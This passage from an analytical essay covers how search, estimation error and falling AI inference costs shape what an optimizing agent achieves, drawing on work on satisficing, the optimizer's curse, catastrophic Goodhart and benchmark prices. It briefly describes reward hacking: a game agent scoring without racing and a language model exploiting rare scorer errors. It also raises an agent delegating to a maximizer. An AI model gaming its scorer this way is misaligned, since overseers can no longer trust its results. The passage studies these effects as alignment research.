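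The project proved that the average will match the target if the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extended this guarantee to several quantities at once in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*.

Many plans can meet the same target, so the agent can choose a safe one. The first rules the project tried for making this choice did not work well. In one test, the agent had a week to collect 14 apples and could harvest at most six a day. One rule meant to avoid extremes made it harvest the maximum six apples on each of the first two days. Another made it wait, then harvest as fast as it could at the end. The project attributed both failures to rules that look only one step ahead, and proposed some that look further.

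The design requires programmers to write the decision procedure by hand, so it doesn't apply to systems that are a single neural network, as most language models are. A more fundamental objection, also raised in the replies to Armstrong, is that an agent might meet its target by making another system maximize. The project acknowledged this problem but did not try to solve it.

### How capable should a maximizer be?

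In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) still have the agent maximize, but limit its capability instead. In their model, a designer can't fully describe what people value, so the agent maximizes an imperfect substitute. The substitute depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

Marklund and colleagues compare two agents that know nothing about what the designer wants. The first also doesn't know how the world works, like a robot with an untrained neural network that falls over and lies there. It is useless but does little damage. The second understands the world perfectly and maximizes an arbitrary objective, which could make the world unrecognisable. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the values of these two agents' results.

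They proved that a fully capable agent can stay above the threshold *V* only if its objective contains enough information about the designer's preferences:

bits ≥ (1/a) × [V log(V/ε) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

Here *a* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome it aimed for, and *ε* is the average value of maximizing the best objective chosen without any information, plus half its standard deviation. If *V* is 0.5, *ε* is 0.001 and *a* is one in a million, the agent needs at least 4 million bits. A designer could easily supply that half a megabyte, so the conclusion depends heavily on how rare good outcomes are. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an AI agent that maintains a company's software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the agent might also need millions or billions of alternatives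 in case the first was out of reach.

In their second result, Marklund and colleagues proved that however little information the designer can provide, some combination of objective and capability limit does better than acting blindly. They penalize the agent for departing from a base distribution of uninformed strategies, using the same formula as Ortega and Braun. This penalty discourages large departures but doesn't set a maximum for each action. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that the penalty belongs to the same mathematical family as quantilizing, which does set one.

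Best-of-n can illustrate why a middle level of capability may be best. Suppose one option in ten is useful and worth 1. One in a million exploits a mistake in the scoring, so it gets the highest score but is worth −1,000. The rest are worth nothing. The expected value is about 0.1 for a single draw, about 0.95 for the highest-scoring of 44 draws, roughly zero for 1,000 draws, and about −632 for a million.

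The ideal number of draws here is 44, but a designer would need to know how common and how damaging the scoring mistakes are to calculate it. The theorem has the same weakness, because it proves that a good limit exists without showing how to find one.

The main objection to the first result is that it assumes the values of outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues also analyse groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the amount of information needed may still be enormous. They leave more realistic kinds of similarity to later work. They also assume the designer fixes the objective in advance, and suggest that feedback while the agent is working could reduce the danger.

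The damage in the model is accidental, so the designer wants to find the right limit and keep to it. A user who wanted the damage would have no reason to stop at 44 draws and would take as many as their resources allowed.

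## Choosing between options that can only be estimated

An agent that examines as many options as its resources allow still has to judge which is best. In the cases so far, examining an option has mostly revealed its exact value. In practice it often gives only an estimate, so an option can rank first because it is good or because the agent overrates it. As the agent compares more options, the best value among them and the largest error both tend to rise, and a wide search therefore selects for error as well as quality.

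### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if its estimates are right on average. They named this effect the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose three options are worth the same and each estimate has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the largest of the three averages 0.85, so the agent gets, on average, 0.85 less than it expects. With 30 equal options, it gets about 2 less.

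The effect is smaller when one option is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart. At a distance of 1, the agent picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and its average disappointment is 0.54. Their original article gave only 0.22 because of a simulation error. At a distance of 3, the agent picks the best option 98 per cent of the time and loses almost nothing. Such clear gaps are rare in wide searches. Among 1,000 draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best is on average only about 0.3 ahead of the second best.

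The table shows what happens when true values also vary. The true values and the errors each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent of the values.

| Options compared | Highest estimate | True value of that option | Best true value, if evaluation were exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

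Half the variation in the estimates comes from true values and half from errors, so on average only half of the apparent gain from an unusually high estimate is real. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) shows that, for bell curves, if estimates and true values have a correlation of ρ, a fraction ρ² of the apparent gain is real. Since the estimates are spread 1/ρ times as widely as the true values, the agent gets ρ² × 1/ρ = ρ times what exact evaluation would have given it. Here ρ is about 0.71.

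The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, so more accurate estimates can help as much as a much longer search. If an agent with unreliable estimates compares a million options instead of 1,000, the true value of its choice rises from 2.3 to 3.4. Evaluating the original 1,000 exactly would raise it to 3.2, which the agent would otherwise need about 250,000 options to reach. Even halving the errors helps as much as examining about 28 times as many options.

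An agent limited to a fixed number of evaluations may therefore do better to examine fewer options more carefully. With 1,000 evaluations, it could evaluate 250 options four times each and average the results, which halves the errors. The option it picks is then worth 2.5 on average instead of 2.3. This works only if the errors in repeated evaluations are independent. Asking the same expert four times won't remove a misconception that affects every answer.

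Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards the average of all the options, with a stronger pull on less reliable estimates. Suppose one option has an estimate of 5 with a typical error of 2, and another has an estimate of 3 with a typical error of 0.5. If true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the corrected estimates are 1 and 2.4, so the agent should choose the second option. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions that its author used a similar method in an article published a year after Smith and Winkler's.

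When all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction lowers them all by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The agent is no longer disappointed, but it picks the same option and its shortfall is just as large. The agent also needs some idea of how large the errors are to make the correction, and it may not have one when it tries something new.

Errors can also make a satisficer stop too early. Suppose an agent with the estimates in the table wants an option worth at least 4 and takes its estimates at face value. On average, it stops after about 430 options, with one that it thinks is worth 4.4 but that is really worth 2.2. If it could evaluate options exactly, it would have to examine nearly 32,000 on average to find one worth at least 4.

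### Errors with heavier tails than the values

Enormous errors are extremely rare when errors follow a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are more common. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. In one of the paper's models, an option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and the agent accepts only options that score above a threshold. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options. This happens because a very high score becomes far more likely to come from an enormous error than from an enormous true value.

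Suppose true values follow the same bell curve as before, but errors follow the earlier Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 2. The highest-scoring of 100 options is then worth about 0.3 on average, compared with 0 for a random draw. That average falls to about 0.08 with 1,000 options and about 0.003 with a million. An agent that understood its own errors would pass over the highest scores and take an option that scores about 3.5, which is worth about 1 on average. Options with that score are common, so this agent gains little from searching widely.

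Penalizing the agent for departing from a base distribution, as in Ortega and Braun's model, doesn't solve the problem. Developers often use this penalty when they train a language model to produce answers that a second model scores highly. Suppose the second model overrates a very rare answer by a million points. If the language model gives that answer once in 100,000 tries, its average score rises by 10, but its behaviour hardly changes, so the penalty is tiny. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score this way without its answers being any better on average than before.

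El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish cases where selecting harder is useless from cases where it does damage. They suggest that when errors follow a power law, selecting a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between scores and true values. If ρ is 0.99, that fraction is 14 per cent. Safely selecting only the top 1 per cent would require a ρ of 0.99995. If the errors instead follow a bell curve, a ρ of 0.99 keeps scores informative down to roughly the top one in 50 billion.

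Thin-tailed errors can also make a search fail if they depend on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The agent measures options worth more than 1 or less than −1 exactly, but its errors on all the others have a standard deviation of 2. Almost every very high score belongs to an ordinary option the agent has overrated, so the options it accepts are worth hardly more than 1, no matter how high a score it requires.

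Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, describe a case in which the worst options have the largest errors. The true values are exponential with a mean of 1, and the errors are heavy-tailed. If the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², options that score above 20 have an average true value of about 0.0025, so the average for a random draw is about 400 times higher. They also show that when values and errors both follow bell curves and values vary more than errors, dependence between the two doesn't stop a search from finding better options.

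It is hard to tell which case applies in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models that score other models' answers, using tens of thousands of text samples. The scores looked mostly thin-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. If the errors were also independent of quality, pushing for higher scores should keep improving the answers. But Kwa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pushing too hard made answers worse, and they think this probably happened because the errors depend on quality.

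### Values with heavier tails than the errors

If true values are heavy-tailed and estimation errors are not, choosing the option with the highest estimate becomes more reliable as the number of options grows. Suppose values follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 2, and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Among ten options, the largest error averages about 15 and the best value about 5.7, so the highest estimate mostly reflects error. Among a million options, the largest error averages only 49 and the best value about 1,800, so the option with the highest estimate is nearly always one of the best.

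Errors may grow in proportion to the value, for example if people misjudge large effects by larger amounts. Suppose each estimate is wrong by a random factor that is between a half and two about two thirds of the time. With the same Pareto values, the option that looks best is on average worth about 79 per cent of what exact evaluation would have found, whether the agent compares 1,000 options or a million. Examining a thousand times as many options therefore still makes the outcome about 32 times as large.

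When both the options' true values and the errors in estimating them are heavy-tailed, the one with the heavier tail mostly determines which option looks best in a wide enough search. The death tolls that Clauset and colleagues studied are heavy-tailed, so an agent that wants to do harm may do more of it by searching more, even with poor estimates. But we can't tell from death tolls which tail is heavier, because they don't include how much harm the attackers expected to do.

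### Actions that nobody can rehearse

Pandora sees what is in a box before she decides whether to keep it. This is impossible for many large actions, because the only way to find out how severe the result will be is to act. For example, an army can test a weapon on a range, but it can't find out how destructive a war will be without fighting it.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar contrast between someone playing a video game and an agent that is part of the world it acts on. The player can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into pictures, and look for the input that gives the best result. The agent in the world has no such function. It takes only one of the actions it considers and never finds out what the others would have done, so it must use a model of the world to compare its options.

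Searching is less worthwhile when an agent must act on estimates it can't check first. Suppose the search cost is 0.01 per option and true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A rational agent that sees true values examines 38 options on average and accepts one worth 2.3. If it sees only estimates as unreliable as those in the table, it examines 28 and accepts one worth about 1.6. Cutting the search cost to 0.001 raises the value of the accepted option to about 2.1, which is still less than the 2.3 it gets by seeing true values at a search cost of 0.01.

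These are averages, and a single action may turn out much more severe than the agent expected. Poor evaluation makes extreme outcomes rarer but doesn't rule them out. The option that looks best among 1,000 is worth 3.2 on average with exact evaluation and 2.3 when estimates are unreliable, but even with unreliable estimates its true value is above 3.2 about one time in ten.

An agent can partly rehearse some actions, by testing each part separately or trying the whole action on a small scale. This reduces the error in its estimates, but by an uncertain amount, because the parts may interact and a large action may provoke responses that a small one doesn't. If the action affects other people, a rehearsal may also alert them.

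### Proofs, simulations and experiments

How much a wide search achieves depends on how accurately and quickly proposed solutions can be checked. A machine can check some solutions by itself, others need a simulation, and many need a physical test.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of machine checking. An AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can then verify every step. Zitnik and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking takes almost no effort in mathematics and in searches for computer programs. Methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have therefore improved on results for problems open for decades. Because evaluation has almost no error, the search rarely selects a candidate that was scored too highly, so extra computing improves the true result.

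However, a machine can verify only what someone has specified. Kwa and colleagues mention an AI agent that learned to score highly in a racing video game without completing the course. The game counted the points correctly, but points were a poor measure of how well the agent raced.

Simulations are also fast, but their errors come from the model of the world they use. Averaging repeated runs doesn't remove these errors because every run uses the same model. Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve as an agent that generates candidate algorithms, keeps the highest-scoring ones and uses them to produce the next generation. When the problem is to find a new material, its highest-scoring candidates are only leads, because someone still has to make the materials and measure them.

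Physical tests can be the most accurate, but they are slow even in an automated laboratory, because cells need time to grow and reactions to finish. Zitnik and colleagues add that a biomedical test often gives only partial information, so an agent may need several tests to evaluate one option.

The same differences apply to harmful options. Cheaper computing should bring an agent closest to its maximum when a computer can reproduce the target exactly, and help least when severity depends on how people, organisms or materials react. If a plan includes steps of both kinds, its outcome is only as predictable as its least predictable important step.

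### A growing queue of untested ideas

A survey of scientists gives some evidence of how much checking slows a search once ideas become easy to generate. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. They found that 41 per cent had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before and 25 per cent had a smaller one. AI saved the scientists who used it nearly seven hours a week on average.

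According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44 per cent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the study, reports that the most common main constraint was physical experiments and data collection, named by 24 per cent overall and 30 per cent in the physical sciences and engineering.

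Checking also takes up some of the time that AI saves. Among scientists who saved time, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of it verifying AI output, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. In a separate study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026, *Science at the Frontier*) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics. Scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise.

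The survey has limits as evidence. Hall points out that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study didn't measure the quality of the untested hypotheses. The queue may therefore have grown because AI made it easier to write down bad ideas, rather than because laboratories can't keep up with good ones. And a quarter of the scientists reported a shorter queue.

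Slow checking may also change which options people consider. Nearly half of the scientists said that AI encouraged them to choose safer, more incremental projects. DeepTech compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, because AI helps most where data are plentiful and results are easy to check. If people who intend harm behave the same way, easier search may lead them to improve familiar methods more often than they try unfamiliar ones, which may have the largest outcomes. But they may behave differently, because scientists have careers to protect.

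### Can AI speed up the checking?

AI may also make evaluations more accurate. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments limit the pace of research, AI can help scientists design the next experiment by comparing hypotheses with far more past results than any person could.

Google DeepMind reports a small test of this. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two drugs based on the literature and decades of experience, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, an AI agent that proposes and ranks hypotheses, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration. With only five drugs, this could easily be luck. If two of the five work and the drugs are divided at random,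 both effective drugs will be among Co-Scientist's three 30 per cent of the time.

Screening can give an agent most of the benefit of testing every option, with far fewer physical tests. Suppose an AI system screens 1,000 options with the unreliable estimates in the table, and a laboratory then measures the ten highest-scoring ones exactly. The best of those ten is worth about 3.0 on average, compared with 1.5 if the ten are picked at random and 3.2 if all 1,000 are measured. If the errors are heavy-tailed, however, the ten highest scores will mostly be mistakes, and testing those options will be only slightly better than testing ten at random.

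Physical testing is also expanding. DeepTech reports that the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million in July 2026 for an automated laboratory, which is due to make and measure more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day. Hall quotes the Stanford biomedical data scientist James Zou as saying that automation still works mainly for some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder when animals are involved.

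An agent that can't rehearse an action can't run a final test on its ten best candidates. Better simulations would still help, because they would reduce the errors in its estimates. If its errors were a quarter as large as those in the table, the option it picked from 1,000 would be worth 3.1 on average, close to the 3.2 it could reach with exact evaluation. But it is hard to know that the errors are that small for an action nobody has ever taken.

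## How fast machine search is getting cheaper

When an AI system generates and compares options, much of the search cost is *inference cost*, the price of running a trained model. Some researchers find that AI gets ten times cheaper every year, and others find that it keeps getting more expensive. Much of this disagreement comes from mixing up three prices: the price of reaching a fixed level of performance, of running the newest models, and of completing a task.

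Suppose this year's best model answers 70 per cent of a set of exam questions correctly and costs $1 a question. A year later, a small model gets the same score for 10 cents a question, while the new best model gets 90 per cent right and costs $5. The price of a 70 per cent score has fallen tenfold, even though the price of running the best model has risen fivefold. The price of finishing a particular job depends on which model the job needs, how much text that model generates and how often it fails.

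### The price of a fixed level of performance

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the lowest prices that companies charged for running each model between April 2024 and November 2025. Companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems). They then fitted the equation

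log(price) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> log(s/(1 − s)) + β<sub>2</sub>t

where s is the model's score as a fraction and t is time in years. The coefficient β<sub>2</sub> shows how fast the price changes when the score stays the same. Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, because a buyer would have no reason to choose it.

The price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions, 11.7-fold on the mathematics and 4.7-fold on the software problems. Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The software estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from a price rise of nearly 50 per cent a year to a 32-fold fall.

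To find out how much of this came from better algorithms, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of the computing. Those prices fell about 4.6-fold a year, and dividing by the yearly improvement in hardware leaves about 3-fold for algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this is close to the rate at which training has become more efficient, which makes the estimate more believable.

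Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, had reported a much wider range in 2025. Across six benchmarks, it found that the price of matching earlier models' scores had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Some of these trends are very short. For example, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to 12 cents that December. The fitted trend is a fall of roughly 900-fold a year, but it is based on only four models over seven months.

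Epoch AI also compared prices per token without counting how many tokens each model used. This overstates the fall, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues add that their data include almost ten times as many models per benchmark and start later, so they miss any unusually fast changes in the technology's first years.

But some of the variation is probably real. When Gundlach and colleagues split the GPQA Diamond results by score, the price of reaching a given score fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Search that requires an ability models have only just acquired may therefore get cheaper much faster than average.

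More recent data suggest a slightly faster fall than Gundlach and colleagues found. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. From 2023, that cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. This is six times the pace for computing in general, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives an example of an even faster fall. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond at a cost of about 30 cents a question, and in mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents.

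*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a far slower decline. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale based on 64 benchmarks. For models of equal capability, the price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and didn't fall at all in the last six months of that period.

Zhu's figure covers the whole range of models on sale, while Emberson and Roodman follow the cheapest model that reaches each score. A searcher who can switch models freely needs only the cheapest one that is good enough, so their faster rate is more relevant here. But it may be too fast, because benchmark questions can leak into training data. A small model that has already seen the questions will score better on them than on new problems, which makes it seem cheaper for its ability than it is. Zhu found signs of such leakage in six of the nine benchmarks tested.

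### The price of the newest models

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on each benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The best models have become larger and reason for longer, which has more than offset the fall in price per token. Du (2026) similarly found that the list price per token of the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years, while the price of flagship models did not fall steadily, because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as other models.

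Part of the apparent progress in AI therefore comes from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved only about half as fast as scores with no limit on cost. On the mathematics and software benchmarks, most of the improvement remained after Gundlach and colleagues took cost into account.

Buyers can often avoid the high price by waiting a little. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, which had been OpenAI's flagship eleven weeks earlier and cost five times as much per token. Luna did better on 9 of the 23 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both, including 7 of the 10 that test professional work or work as an agent. It was much worse at recalling details from long documents, scoring 41 per cent against GPT-5.5's 82.

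### The price of a finished task

The price of answering an exam question is a poor guide to what an agent would pay to complete the whole tasks that a complicated plan requires. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports what several models cost on long AI research and engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, 0.790, and cost an average of $89.90 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50, and the cheapest model cost $3.90 but scored somewhat lower. Someone who insists on the best result may therefore pay more than five times as much for a small improvement.

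It is less clear how the price of completing a task changes over time. Zhu could not establish that it had fallen for models of equal capability, but the token counts came from only one date and covered few of the cheapest models.

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that agents' costs may be growing faster than their abilities. Ord used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, where length is how long the task takes a person. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given time horizon by its length to get an hourly cost, which can be compared with a wage.

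At their cheapest, the agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more on tasks near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but warned that the data covered few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates.

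Jean-Stanislas Denain replied in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that Ord had compared only models that were the best available at release. Once one model can do something, others soon do it for less. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Denain estimated that the cost of matching a given result generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, but noted that small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than on other work.

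Ord and Denain could both be right, because Ord's figures concern the newest models and Denain's concern a fixed level of ability. The sharper disagreement is about whether the newest agents are becoming more expensive relative to people. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* points out that a model may use more computing because it is doing a bigger job, for which a person would also charge more. The price becomes a problem only if it rises as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same job.

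Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured that fraction in a more detailed analysis of METR's data. It was about 3 per cent for successful attempts at tasks near each model's time horizon, and showed no upward trend. Redwood also estimated that time horizons would have doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether users accepted any price or paid at most 1/32 of what a person would cost.

The same analysis argues that Ord's method overstates hourly costs. A model's time horizon depends partly on tasks much longer than the horizon, so the budget needed to reach that horizon must cover those tasks too. Ord divided this budget by the shorter time horizon. GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon of one to two hours, but when it succeeded at tasks of that length, the median cost was only $1.29.

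Redwood Research's evidence seems stronger on this point, because it uses the estimated cost of individual attempts and covers more models. Counting failed attempts raised the fraction for three early reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, but barely changed it for most of the others. A user who needs the task done must also pay for repeated attempts. If each attempt costs 3 per cent of a person's fee and half of them fail, retrying until one succeeds costs about 6 per cent on average, which is still very cheap. But this works only if the agent can tell when an attempt has failed, which is the hardest part of many real tasks.

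### What falling prices do to the stopping point

If the cost of a look falls tenfold every year, it falls a thousandfold in three years. The earlier formulas for the reservation value give the effect on a rational agent. The table compares this rate with three others, assuming that each holds for three years and that inference is the whole search cost. The fourfold rate, a cautious estimate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), counts only improvements in hardware and algorithms.

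| Yearly fall in price | Fall over three years | Exponential, mean 1: added to z | Pareto, exponent 3: z multiplied by | Pareto, exponent 2: z multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Zhu) | 4.6-fold | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 4-fold (*From AGI to ASI*) | 64-fold | 4.2 | 8 | 64 |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 6.9 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 13-fold (Emberson and Roodman) | 2,200-fold | 7.7 | 47 | 2,200 |

If option values are exponentially distributed and the search cost starts at 0.01, a thousandfold fall in that cost raises the reservation value from 4.6 to 11.5. The agent examines a thousand times as many options and chooses one about two and a quarter times as severe. The same fall in cost has a much larger effect when the options are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example of a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and a maximum of 10,000, it raised the average outcome from 2 per cent of the maximum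 to 99 per cent.

These figures assume the agent can pay for as much searching as it finds worthwhile. With exponent 2 and no maximum, it would also need to spend a thousand times as much in total. If its budget stays the same, it can afford a thousand times as many looks, and the best option it finds is about 32 times as severe with exponent 2 and 10 times as severe with exponent 3. With exponential values, a fixed budget doesn't change the gain, because a rational agent's total spending stays the same anyway.

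The other assumption, that inference makes up the whole search cost, matters even more. Suppose computing and a physical test each account for half the cost of a look. Making the computing a thousand times cheaper then only halves the total. If computing accounts for 90 per cent, the total falls about tenfold, and even at 99 per cent only about 91-fold. After that, further falls in the price of AI have almost no effect unless they also make testing cheaper or reduce the number of tests.

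The disagreement about prices matters less than these two assumptions. A thousandfold fall takes about three years if prices drop tenfold a year, five years if they drop fourfold, and more than 13 years at Zhu's rate. But if an agent has to test everything physically, its total search cost will never fall that far, however fast AI prices drop.

### Cheaper looks and better candidates

Lower prices let an agent draw more often from the same base distribution, while a stronger model changes the distribution so that each draw is more likely to be good. For example, a chess player could look for a better move by considering a thousand random ones, or by becoming a stronger player and considering three.

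The theory lets us compare the effects of better options and cheaper search. Suppose a better model doubles the value of every option the agent draws. With exponential values and a cost of 0.01 per draw, the reservation value rises from 4.6 to 10.6. Cheaper search alone would produce the same rise only if the cost per draw fell 400-fold. With Pareto values, doubling every option is equivalent to only an 8-fold fall in cost if the exponent is 3, and a 4-fold fall if it is 2. Better options therefore matter most when extreme values are very rare, because drawing more often then achieves little. When the tail is heavy, a weaker model can make up much of the difference if it is cheap enough to run.

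*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how good AI models are at choosing what to try next, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted their results, but the same separate coding agent always ran them, so that the tested model's programming skill would not affect the measurement. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end AI chip.

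They also recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same coding agent and the same limits, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. They then compared the chip time a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts' best attempts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An hour of chip time cost the same for both, so the gain came from choosing better experiments and learning more from them.

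Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results has doubled much more slowly, about every 14.6 months. For someone who wants to do harm, greater efficiency would mostly make a given severity of harm easier to reach, while better final results would make the harm more severe.

An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip and the other AI agents, while a human attempt cost $9,123, mostly because of the expert's time. If thinking keeps getting cheaper, agents can buy more of it for each experiment, which can also help them make better choices. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose about 1.4-fold for 53 per cent more money, although the confidence interval includes no improvement.

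Skipping experiments whose results a model can predict would lower the testing costs that cheaper computing doesn't affect. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the results of earlier ones. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from simply repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows.

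The models found nothing fundamentally new. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the final solutions, and none contained a major component absent from the published literature. Most either followed a known recipe or combined several. Only 20 per cent of the human experts' solutions followed a known recipe, whereas most solutions from the less efficient AI attempts did. The experts invented nothing either, so the problems may not have required it. Still, the result fits a search that gets through known options more efficiently without adding many new ones.

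The problems also had quick and accurate scoring, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which left it more exposed to the optimizer's curse.

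## What many parallel AI instances add to a search

Falling prices let an agent examine more options, and AI also lets it examine many of them at the same time. A laboratory that wants a hundred more chemists has to recruit them, but anyone with enough computing power can run a hundred copies, or *instances*, of the same model at once. This shortens the search. Any improvement in the result depends on how much the instances' ideas differ and whether anyone can tell which idea is best.

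### Saving time by looking at everything at once

Weitzman's Pandora opens one box at a time, but his example of alpha and omega also shows the gains and losses from searching in parallel. An organisation that develops both technologies at once always pays for both. If development takes no time, its expected result is 75, compared with 78 for trying omega first. With Weitzman's delays and interest rate, the gap shrinks to 0.4 (55.9 against 56.3), because developing both at once takes two periods, whereas trying omega first usually takes three.

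In Stigler's original theory of shopping, the buyer decides beforehand how many shops to visit. Morgan (1983), in *Search and Optimal Sample Sizes*, let the searcher choose at each stage whether to stop and, if not, how many options to examine next. He also worked out when it is best to examine them one at a time. Morgan and Manning (1985), in *Optimal Search*, gave general results for searchers who choose both the number of rounds and the size of each. Examining one option per round and doing the whole search in a single round are special cases.

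Suppose option values are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, each look costs 0.01, and a round takes an hour however many looks it includes. The table shows how well a rational agent does with rounds of three different sizes. The second and third columns assume that waiting costs nothing.

| Looks per round | Average hours | Average looks | Result after costs, if waiting is free | Result after costs, if each hour costs 0.1 |
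|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4.61 | 2.21 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 102 | 4.58 | 3.87 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 135 | 4.31 | 4.18 |

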